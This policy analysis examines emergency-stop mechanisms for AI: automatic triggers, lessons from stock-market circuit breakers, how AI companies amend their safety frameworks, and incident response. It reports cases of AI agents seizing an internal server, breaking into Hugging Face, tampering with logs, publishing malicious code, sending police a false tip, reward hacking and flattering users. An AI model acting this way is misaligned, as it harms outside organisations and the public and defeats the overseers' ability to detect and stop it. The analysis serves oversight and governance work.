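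They also argue that no amount of monitoring or intervention changes the chance of catastrophe when the harm is irreversible, and that only prevention does. The proof assumes that a reviewer cannot intercept the irreversible action. This is reasonable for a payment that clears instantly, but less so for an attack that an AI agent prepares over several hours, when somebody could still stop it before the irreversible step.

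A rough estimate can still be good enough. In the first version of the example, the council is the cheapest option over a wide range of damage rates, with the highest more than 150 times the lowest. Someone who guessed $1.6 million an hour and was wrong by a factor of ten in either direction would still choose correctly. Near a boundary, though, the formula's result depends mostly on the assumptions used.

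### Triggers that don't wait for a person

Some harms happen too fast for any committee to respond in time. Perez describes a scenario in which an AI agent sells its owner's investments faster than the owner can read the confirmations, and undoing the trades is slow, costly and incomplete. With an automatic trigger, people decide in advance which measurement and threshold should stop the system, and software halts it when the measurement crosses the threshold.

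In the worked example, software that has a standing cost of $2 million and acts within a minute would cost about $2.9 million a year against harm of $200 million an hour, before counting false alarms. The cheapest human option would cost $20.4 million. If each false alarm costs $1 million, the software remains cheaper with up to 17 false alarms a year. Against harm of $10 million an hour, the council's cost is much closer to the software's, and the software remains cheaper only with up to two false alarms a year.

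*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes automatic triggers for markets in which many AI agents deal with one another. Signs such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents or one group monopolising a resource would activate them. The response would begin with higher transaction costs or a limit on how often particular agents can act, and could extend to pausing all non-essential activity. Full operation would resume only after the anomaly had been classified and, if necessary, contained, which takes time even if the halt is immediate.

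Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, tested an automatic halt to trading by AI agents in simulation. They showed three language models a fake report that a company was under investigation, and the models usually sold their entire holding. When 400 agents in a simulated market followed these recorded decisions, the price fell by more than 9%. Automatically freezing the agents' orders, without waiting for any model to respond, reduced the fall to 1.1%.

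The freeze began when the price fell by more than three times its normal variation within a minute. In calm hours it also halted 400 agents based on a DeepSeek model 0.6 times an hour on average, or about four times in a normal US trading day. Raising the threshold to five times cut this to 0.2 an hour. With agents based on a Gemini model, which traded more, the same change only cut false halts from 2.4 to 1.5 an hour, so a threshold that suits one model may not suit another.

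The choice of automatic action also mattered. Wang and Saxena tried a rule that sold an agent's shares once it had lost 3%, instead of stopping it from trading. The first sales pushed other agents past the same limit, and the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks. Faster decisions also made a crash worse. When agents based on the DeepSeek model decided every minute instead of every four, a crash that began elsewhere deepened from 17.3% to 35.9%. The simulation assumes that the stock has a stable underlying value and that some traders buy when the price drops below it, which makes recovery easier than it might be in a real panic.

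### What stock markets learned

Stock exchanges have used automatic halts, called circuit breakers, for almost four decades. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) traces how the American rules changed. After the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in a day in October 1987, exchanges agreed to halt trading whenever it dropped 250 points, then about 12%. They later raised the threshold to 350 points, but share prices had risen much faster, so by October 1997 a fall of only 4.5% triggered a halt. The market reopened and fell further, and a second halt closed it early for the day. The consensus afterwards was that neither halt had been justified.

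Because the rule's thresholds were set in points rather than percentages, it had become far stricter as the index rose, even though it was unchanged for most of that time. Exchanges overcorrected in 1998 by setting the first threshold at 10%. On 6 May 2010 the index fell about 9% within minutes and rebounded without triggering the halt. A separate five-second pause in one futures market began that afternoon, at about the moment the fall ended. Under rules approved in 2012 and in force since April 2013, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, for another 15 if it falls 13%, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%.

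The 7% rule halted trading four times in March 2020, once one second after the opening. The futures exchange CME halted trading manually after hearing of each breach on a conference call. Its halts came about a minute after the breaches, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in the meantime.

The working group brought together the stock exchanges and FINRA, which oversees brokers, with advisers from large trading firms. It concluded that the halts seemed to have calmed the market without doing harm. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices became more volatile just after trading resumed, but that the halts increased purchases of the hardest-hit stocks and helped stabilise the market overall. But Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, said in an interview reported in Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that trading would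 probably have been fine without the halts, because there had been no obvious signs of market dysfunction beforehand.

Chen's main worry is the "magnet effect", in which investors who expect a halt sell early to avoid being trapped, and their sales bring the halt closer. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) derived this effect from a mathematical model and found matching patterns in American trading data, where volatility and trading both rose as the market approached the threshold. The working group saw no such effect at 7% or 13%, partly because prices kept falling after the 7% halts without reaching 13%. But this does not show whether the approach of the first halt had hurried anyone into selling. The pattern in Chen's data is not proof that the circuit breaker caused it either, because volatility usually rises in falling markets.

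China's stock market circuit breaker is the clearest warning. From 1 January 2016, a 5% move in the CSI 300 index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On 4 January trading halted at 13:12 and the market closed at 13:33, less than seven minutes after reopening. On 7 January trading halted at 9:42 and the market closed at 9:58, about a minute after reopening. The regulator suspended the rule from 8 January, after four trading days. Its spokesman denied that the rule was the main cause of the slump but, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), admitted that its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect".

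In *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, Jian, Zhu and colleagues compared those days with a period just before the rule took effect. Sudden price jumps became more likely as the index neared a threshold, but only while the rule was in force. They found no similar change in the general trend or in ordinary volatility, so the evidence supports a limited form of the magnet effect. In *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, Kim, Suardi and Zhao concluded that the halts made the market slower to find the right prices and added to volatility.

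The Chinese thresholds were only two percentage points apart, and the second closed the market for the day, so investors had good reason to sell as soon as the first halt ended. American officials had identified almost the same flaw after 1997. An AI company that published a warning limit just below its shutdown limit could create a similar rush, as customers hurried to finish their work before losing access.

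Narrow automatic halts can cause trouble too. American rules pause trading in an individual security for at least five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a band around its recent average for 15 seconds. On 24 August 2015, these pauses stopped trading in 302 of 1,569 exchange-traded funds, which hold many securities but trade like a single share (Gerig and Murphy, 2016, *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*). The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* counts 1,278 halts in a slightly wider group of 327 products, about four for each. Each halt was small, but together they disrupted much of the market. The article reports that regulators found opening procedures and trading rules had made the volatility worse. The same rule failed in the opposite way in Wang and Saxena's simulation, where it did not pause trading in any of 300 runs with the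 fake report, because the agents sold over about four minutes and the recent average fell along with the price.

A fixed threshold also works differently as conditions change. The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) reports that on 6 November 2026, South Korea's exchange halted share trading for 20 minutes after an 8% fall, its tenth use of a circuit breaker that year. The US market-wide circuit breaker halted trading on only five days between 1988 and the end of March 2020. Chen recommends matching thresholds to a market's normal volatility and looking for direct evidence of disorderly trading instead of relying on price alone. Such evidence is harder to reduce to a number that software can check within a second.

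## How quickly can AI companies change their own safety rules?

AI companies set their own danger thresholds and can change them without anyone else's permission. They publish these thresholds in frontier AI frameworks, their rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models, such as help with making biological weapons. American stock exchanges, by contrast, must file changes to their circuit breakers with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which normally publishes them for comment before deciding whether to approve them.

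### Who can amend a framework

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has the most explicit amendment procedure. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose a change. The board approves it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and list what changed.

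Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Changes to the framework go through the same process. Google DeepMind promises to review its *Frontier Safety Framework* at least once a year but does not specify who must approve a change.

| Framework | Version | Who proposes | Who approves | Public notice | Waiting period |
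|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, July 2026 (first version September 2023) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, in consultation with the Trust | On or before the effective date | None |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | 2, April 2025 (first version December 2023) | Not specified; the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposals | Chief executive or a delegate; a board committee can reverse the decision | No promise of advance notice | None |
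| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 3, September 2025 (first version May 2024) | Not specified | Not specified | No promise of advance notice | None |

Drafting and consultation take time, and a large rewrite may take months. But outsiders cannot use that time to object if they don't know what the company is considering.

Anthropic gives its customers more warning of policy changes than it gives the public. It published its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), which covers what customers may do with its models, on 8 October, and the update took effect on 12 November. Customers need those five weeks to make their products comply. People whom a weaker safety policy might put at risk have no contract with the company and no comparable period to respond.

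### Five versions in nineteen weeks

The first version of Anthropic's policy lasted almost thirteen months. Between 24 February and 8 July 2026, the company put five versions into effect, according to the policy's changelog.

Some of the changes made the policy stricter. Version 3.2, in April, let the Trust request an outside review of the company's risk reports and gave it a veto over the choice of reviewers. A mandatory waiting period would have delayed that improvement too.

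A comment period might have caught problems in other changes before they took effect. After version 3.0 came out, readers told Anthropic that its threshold for AI-driven research was ambiguous. A doubling of "the rate of progress" could mean that AI systems were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant the first, but by then the rule had been in force for five weeks.

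In version 3.4, Anthropic revised the same threshold again, specifying that a model would not cross it if overall AI progress held steady or slowed, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI's help. The company explained that the threshold was meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement and was hard to define, which may well be right. But Anthropic had acknowledged in February that it was getting harder to be confident that its models were below the earlier version. When a company redefines a limit as its models approach it, outsiders have good reason to want to check the new definition before it applies.

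On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote so that its stricter security standard, ASL-3, no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Eight days later, the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, publicly criticised Anthropic for weakening the requirement just before the company had to meet it.

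Anthropic reasoned that the biological and chemical threats behind the standard involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It argued that these people were more likely to gain access through a published way around the safeguards than through theft of the model, which few employees could carry out. The argument is plausible for weapons, though a stolen model could also cause harm in other ways. Nobody outside the company had a chance to dispute it before the release.

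OpenAI has faced a similar problem with its highest danger level, "Critical". In August 2026 it concluded that its upcoming Astra system might have reached that level for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because models were approaching or reaching the framework's thresholds. OpenAI was also strengthening its monitoring and had paused some training, so it was not simply relaxing its safeguards, but it was changing the rules for its most dangerous models just as those rules began to apply.

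### Loosening the rules because a rival has

Most emergency channels let someone stop a danger sooner. Some AI frameworks also contain one that lets a company relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without adequate protection.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that lets it lower its requirements for a type of capability if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a model with High or Critical capabilities of that type and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and remain more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium" risk, and that safety experts were split over the new framework. Some praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily. Steven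 Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the company's list of changes omitted its reduced commitment to test fine-tuned versions of its models.

Google DeepMind set a vaguer condition in its February 2025 framework. The company wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

The argument for these clauses is that a safeguard does less good once people can get the same help elsewhere. If anyone can download a model that designs pathogens, a second company prevents little extra harm by withholding its own, while scientists lose a tool that might help them respond. A company might also abandon an absolute promise under enough competitive pressure, so it is better to agree in advance on the conditions for relaxing it.

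However, the company that wants to release a model also decides whether the trigger has been met, and it may have only limited information about a rival's safeguards. "More protective than the rival" is also a weak limit if several companies rely on it. Suppose one company's filter blocks 99% of requests for help with a weapon and a rival's blocks 80%. The first company could drop to 85% and still be more protective. A third company could then cite both of them to justify weakening its own filter. Each may be right that it has added only a little risk, but the total risk keeps rising.

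OpenAI's clause also sets no date by which the company must restore its earlier safeguards, even if the rival repairs or withdraws its model. In South Africa, a government that invokes an emergency has to return to parliament within 21 days, whereas OpenAI could keep the lower safeguards until it chose to review them.

### Anthropic's abandoned pledge

Anthropic's first exception, in its 2023 policy, was much narrower. The company envisaged loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it. It would have done so only in consultation with governments.

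By 2025 the condition for weakening safeguards was easier to meet. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained its central pledge not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. But a footnote allowed weaker safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. If Anthropic used this exception, it had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

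In February 2026, version 3.0 removed the pledge itself. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard alone. It sets public goals in its safety roadmaps but describes them as "not hard commitments". It also publishes regular risk reports explaining why it considers the benefits of its models worth the risks.

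Anthropic's main reason for the change was a collective action problem. If one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The policy acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen", but Anthropic thought it likely enough to prepare for. In effect, the company changed the permanent rule in anticipation of an emergency, when it could have kept the rule and used the exception if the emergency came.

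*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance think tank GovAI, credits the new version with being more honest about the constraints on a single company, but raises the concern that other developers might use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The paper also sees value in the risk reports, since Anthropic could use them to warn that the industry's overall risk is too high even while going ahead itself. Chris Painter of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, worried that without fixed thresholds that force a decision, danger might grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

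Anthropic's new policy has a check that OpenAI's clause about rivals lacks. Normally, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, points out that both the board and the Trust must approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

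Anthropic also retained some commitments to delay. If it is about to build what it calls a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It therefore depends on the company's own view of its rivals, and Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often know too little about them to be sure.

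The dispute looks somewhat different after November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that stopping or pausing AI development was infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Yet he also wanted the industry to slow down and announced the release pause that Eadicicco reported. The pause shows that a company can accept some delay without an agreement binding its rivals, but not how long it would hold out if they pulled ahead. Anthropic can also end a pause it chose for itself more easily than one it had promised in advance.

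### Rules that shape a model's behaviour

A company can change how its model behaves without amending its safety framework. Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, which describes the values and priorities the model should have. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Both companies also use system prompts, which are instructions a model receives before a user's first message.

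| Document | Who approves a change | Public notice | How a change reaches users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution for Claude (January 2026 version) | Not specified in the document | Anthropic publishes the text; no set notice period | Mainly through training |
| OpenAI's Model Spec (first version May 2024) | Not specified in the document | Dated versions and a public list of changes; no set notice period | Mainly through training |
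| System prompts for Claude's apps | No published procedure | Anthropic publishes dated versions | As soon as the company installs them |
| System prompts for Grok | Internal review | xAI has published them since May 2025 | As soon as the company installs them |

No waiting period applies to any of these. Training takes time, so a new constitution doesn't immediately change a model already in use, but outsiders cannot inspect the training as it happens. OpenAI announced in February 2025 that it would no longer write a blog post about every update to the Model Spec, so people have to check the published versions themselves.

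A company's training may also depart from its published constitution. Someone inside the company could train a model to favour a politician without changing the constitution, and a waiting period for changes to the constitution would not prevent this. The Tornado Cash attacker exploited the same kind of gap by replacing a program after voters had read and approved it. Anthropic's safety policy includes a plan to keep logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for training that departs from the constitution.

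### The night someone rewrote Grok's instructions

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone at Elon Musk's company xAI changed the system prompt for Grok, the chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X. Grok began mentioning claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa to people who had asked about unrelated subjects, such as baseball.

The next day, xAI announced that the change was unauthorised. The change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which broke the company's internal policies. xAI did not name the person responsible. The company already required a review of prompt changes, but the person had got around it. The rule evidently depended on employees following it, unlike a timelock, which software enforces.

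It was the second such incident in three months. In February, users found that Grok's prompt told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had made the change without asking for approval.

After the May incident, xAI promised three things:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change.
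- It would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review.
- It would have staff monitoring Grok's answers around the clock, to catch problems that automated systems missed.

The second of these addresses the actual failure, as long as no single employee can switch the checks off. Publishing changes makes bad ones easier to discover, but xAI did not promise to publish a change before using it.

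In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. This time xAI blamed one of its own updates, which included instructions to be blunt and not worry about offending people. xAI had also recently added a line to Grok's published prompts telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and removed it as the scandal grew. A review by colleagues can stop a rogue employee, but it offers less protection when the company wants the change and has misjudged its effects.

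### What California requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, legally requires large developers to publish a frontier AI framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. These rules apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. If a company makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

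SB 53 gives a company 30 days after changing its framework to explain the change, whereas American agencies must normally give 30 days' notice before a rule takes effect. A company could therefore weaken its framework on the first of the month, act on the weaker version the next day, and explain the change at the end of the month.

The public might learn of a weakened rule sooner if it affected a new model, because the law also requires large developers to publish a report when they release a model, including the steps they took under their framework. But models used only internally aren't covered in the same way, and by the time a report came out, the public could only react to a decision already made.

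The requirement to justify changes is still useful because a company has to publish its reasons, so journalists, employees and the state attorney general can compare them with what it does. SB 53 also allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer breaks its own framework. The penalties make published promises more serious, but they also give a company a reason to amend an inconvenient promise before breaking it, or to promise less in the first place.

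The legal duty may not cover every document that outsiders consider a company's safety rules. Anthropic addresses SB 53's requirements in a separate compliance framework, and its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet California and EU law. That document builds on the company's Preparedness Framework. A change to either company's better-known policy might therefore not count as a change to the framework that SB 53 regulates.

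European rules require faster notice to a smaller audience. Developers that have signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give the EU's AI Office an updated framework within five business days of confirming it. Here too, the company can make the change before notifying the regulator.

### Outsiders with a right to know

A few outsiders are entitled to earlier warning. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the trustees' right to advance notice of certain key actions by the company. The Responsible Scaling Policy also gives them the right to be consulted on amendments, but it sets no minimum consultation period, and the board can proceed if the trustees disagree.

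The Trust has more influence through the board. Under Anthropic's securities filing of October 2026, made to prepare for selling shares to the public, the Trust has the right to elect a majority of directors, with extra approval requirements for one seat. Trustees who thought the board had weakened the safety policy could eventually replace most of the directors. That power is a strong deterrent, but using it would take time, and the amended policy would apply in the meantime.

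The Trust's independence also has limits. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a single special share would give the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Outside shareholders would find it hard to defend the Trust because, as Sharma notes, to enforce the trust agreement in court they would need to hold at least 10% of a defined group of voting shares for a year beforehand and throughout the case. The trustees, the company and the holder of the founders' share can also enforce the agreement, but the last two could be the ones the Trust was trying to restrain.

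Public officials provide the outside check on OpenAI. In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California let it turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a public mission as well as profit. Under their conditions, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors, who must consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. Delaware's attorney general is also entitled to advance notice of significant changes to OpenAI's corporate governance.

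That notice would cover an attempt to take power away from the foundation, but it would not clearly cover raising a risk threshold in the Preparedness Framework, since the same people would still run the company under the same structure.

A different condition protects better against a weakened framework. It lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee stop OpenAI from releasing a model even if the model meets the company's risk thresholds, so the committee keeps this power if OpenAI relaxes them. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not on the corporation's, though he may observe the corporation's meetings. The committee still has to learn of a problem and act before the release, because the conditions don't impose a waiting period.

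## How fast do AI companies stop a system that is going wrong?

OpenAI's safety committee can block a release, but stopping a model that is already running takes a different procedure. Engineers call it incident response, and AI companies borrowed it from computer security. It has six steps:

1. Detect: software, an employee, a customer or a stranger notices something wrong.
2. Assess: responders work out whether the problem is real, how bad it is and what is causing it.
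3. Decide: somebody with the authority chooses whether to act, and with what scope.
4. Contain: engineers stop the harm from continuing or spreading.
5. Notify: the company tells the people affected, the authorities and sometimes the public.
6. Restore: somebody allows normal use again, ideally after fixing the cause.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* puts detection and triage (sorting alerts by urgency) first, then investigation and containment, then reports to authorities. But in real incidents, responders often have to contain a problem before they understand it, so some halts will turn out to have been unnecessary.

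### Between doing nothing and shutting down

In *Deployment corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, set out an early plan for handling AI incidents after a model's release. They were concerned that some catastrophic risks might emerge only then. Their plan had four phases: preparation, monitoring, carrying out the correction, and recovery. They expected companies to hesitate, because withdrawing a model can hurt the company.

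A later report from the same group, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), lists tools that a company can combine. The company can limit how often people use a model, which slows misuse without ending it. It can bar particular users or uses, or remove one feature, such as web browsing, and leave the rest running. It can also return a deployed model to an earlier version. The most drastic option is to shut the model down. All of these tools require the company to control access to the model, and it cannot take back a model that people have downloaded and run on their own computers.

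The 2023 plan was mainly about models that customers were using. In 2026, the most serious known incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened in tests, some involving models the companies never meant to sell. The testers had turned off safeguards against hacking to measure what the models could do. Suspending internal use has therefore become an important tool.

Companies now also roll back models during training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model in February, after the model showed signs of earning rewards without doing the assigned tasks. In April the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of them.

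### Six incidents

The table gives the time from the start of each incident to its detection, then the time to decide and to contain it.

| Incident | Time to detect | Time to decide | Time to contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| An update makes ChatGPT flatter its users, 25 April 2025 | About 2 days | Less than a day | Partial fix the same night; rollback began on 28 April and took about a day |
| OpenAI's agents take over an internal server, 26 June 2026 | 1 day | 8 days, after staff first advised against stopping | Same day (5 July), but tests resumed on 7 July |
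| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, from 11 July 2026 | 8 days | About a day | Tests stopped on 20 July; last known copy of the models shut down on 29 July |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems, from April 2026 | Up to about 3 months | Same day | Same day (23 July) |
| A Claude model enters another outside system, January 2026 | About 7 months | No new decision needed | The July halt had already covered these tests |
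| A Claude model sends police a false tip, 18 July 2026 | About 2 months | Unclear | Live internet access off by 9 October |

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, too eager to please. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI watched the reaction over a weekend and decided by Sunday that the update was a mistake. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, spreading the rollback over about a day to keep the service stable. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

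OpenAI rolled the model back quickly, but it had been warned before the release. Some of its expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company considered this warning but went ahead, because it had no specific test for sycophancy and its other tests and user trials looked good.

### The warnings before Hugging Face

According to a timeline of the Hugging Face incident that OpenAI published in a technical report, staff had seen signs of trouble well before the break-in. In late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages on an improvised message board and using the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about agents' activity inside OpenAI's research systems. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

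The agents kept going until late on 4 July, when their activity crashed the server they were using. Responders investigating the failure found that someone had gained administrator control of the server. They took it offline on 5 July, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions, and let the tests resume on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or how much the agents were cooperating. Four days later, the agents had gained access to Hugging Face's systems.

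The alert that led to a lasting halt came on 19 July and concerned activity inside OpenAI, not at Hugging Face. OpenAI had already contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data, as Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found stolen Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled some while dealing with the attack, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

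OpenAI stopped the tests that day and disclosed the incident the next day, but took longer to find everything else. It reported shutting down all work involving that family of models by 23 July and stopped training the main one on 25 July, but on 29 July it found another copy still running. It has since been building tools to halt tests company-wide by type of agent or task.

Problems are also harder to detect when agents interfere with the evidence. METR investigated the incident with help from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and that their efforts to cheat on the test included trying to tamper with logs. Responders who rely on logs that an agent can change may reach the wrong conclusion even if they check them promptly.

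### Looking back through the records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review on 23 July, found signs of trouble within hours, and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything.

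In one of these incidents, Claude put malicious software on PyPI, a public registry of code. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had run it. Anthropic learned of the incident only through the later review. In another, the model realised that its target was real and stopped by itself, though an older model in a similar position had carried on. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated cases and not a controlled comparison.

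*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the first review, which covered 141,006 test runs, missed one incident from January. Staff found it in August while gathering records for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

Less serious incidents kept turning up. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of unintended action on real websites. The company says these had minimal impact. In one, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was trying out tasks on random web pages and sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model sent the tip on 18 July and that the police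 did not know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. The police website had marked the tip as spam, so no detective acted on it.

The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). The suspension has no fixed end date and will last until Anthropic itself has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches this kind of behaviour.

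### Was detection the problem?

In most of these cases, the company took days or months to notice the incident and a day or less to decide what to do. Removing a signature or a meeting from the procedure would therefore have saved very little time.

The June incident is an important exception. OpenAI's security tool detected the activity within a day, and staff correctly traced it to the company's own agents but judged that it was not serious enough to stop. This failure of judgement came two weeks before the break-in and preceded the eight days in July that could be counted as a failure of detection. Stopping that one test might not have prevented the break-in, since OpenAI shut down the server on 5 July and then restarted the tests. But the people who decided to restart them had evidence that agents had already taken over a server. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, it could have responded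 earlier to some of the early signals.

Anthropic had a similar problem when its automated monitors flagged some training tasks as flawed and human reviewers wrongly dismissed the flags as false alarms. As a result, the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

Slow detection can result from an earlier decision about how closely to monitor. Anthropic checked some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. OpenAI monitored its models' written reasoning mainly when employees used them for coding, and much less in research. Both companies made these choices before anything had gone wrong, and closer monitoring would have cost money and slowed research. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the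 estimate after it knew what to look for.

These cases are also a poor guide to how fast a company would act if stopping were expensive. Halting an internal test delays researchers, but no customer loses a service. OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update within days, but it had the previous version ready to restore. A company that had to withdraw its most profitable model with no replacement might take much longer to decide.

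### Who can order a halt

OpenAI has published the clearest rule for when staff below top management can stop a system. Under changes it made after July, its most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and the people who respond may end the experiment themselves. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of the monitor flagging a problem, so a pause should come within about an hour of the flag, which is roughly as fast as the security councils of blockchain protocols act.

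Under the new rule, staff who are unsure about an alert must stop the test, which can continue only if the alert is plainly false. On 27 June the test continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop it. The new rule would have required a stop, since that alert was not plainly false. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answered the page. Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked, has made a similar change. The break-in began on a Saturday, and according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), serious alerts now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

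If most alerts are false, researchers will lose work to automatic pauses, and they may press the security team to raise the threshold or dismiss alerts more readily. The "conclusively" standard will help prevent this only if someone later checks the dismissed alerts. OpenAI also says it still needs to clarify who may make the larger decisions in such an incident, including isolating systems and approving their return to use.

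OpenAI's leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group, are above the on-call staff. The Safety and Security Committee can block a release, but that power would not have helped in July because the main model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. According to the technical report, the committee provides independent oversight of safety and security, and OpenAI's governance bodies reviewed the repairs afterwards. Neither role clearly includes the power to stop an internal experiment while it is running.

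Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published less about who can order an urgent stop. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the main decisions about risk. An earlier version of its safety policy promised procedures and drills for pausing training and restricting access to a model in an emergency. In its account of 23 July, the company says that "we" stopped the evaluations, without naming a role. Google DeepMind's framework has governance bodies decide whether safeguards are adequate for a release, which is a procedure for planned launches rather than emergencies.

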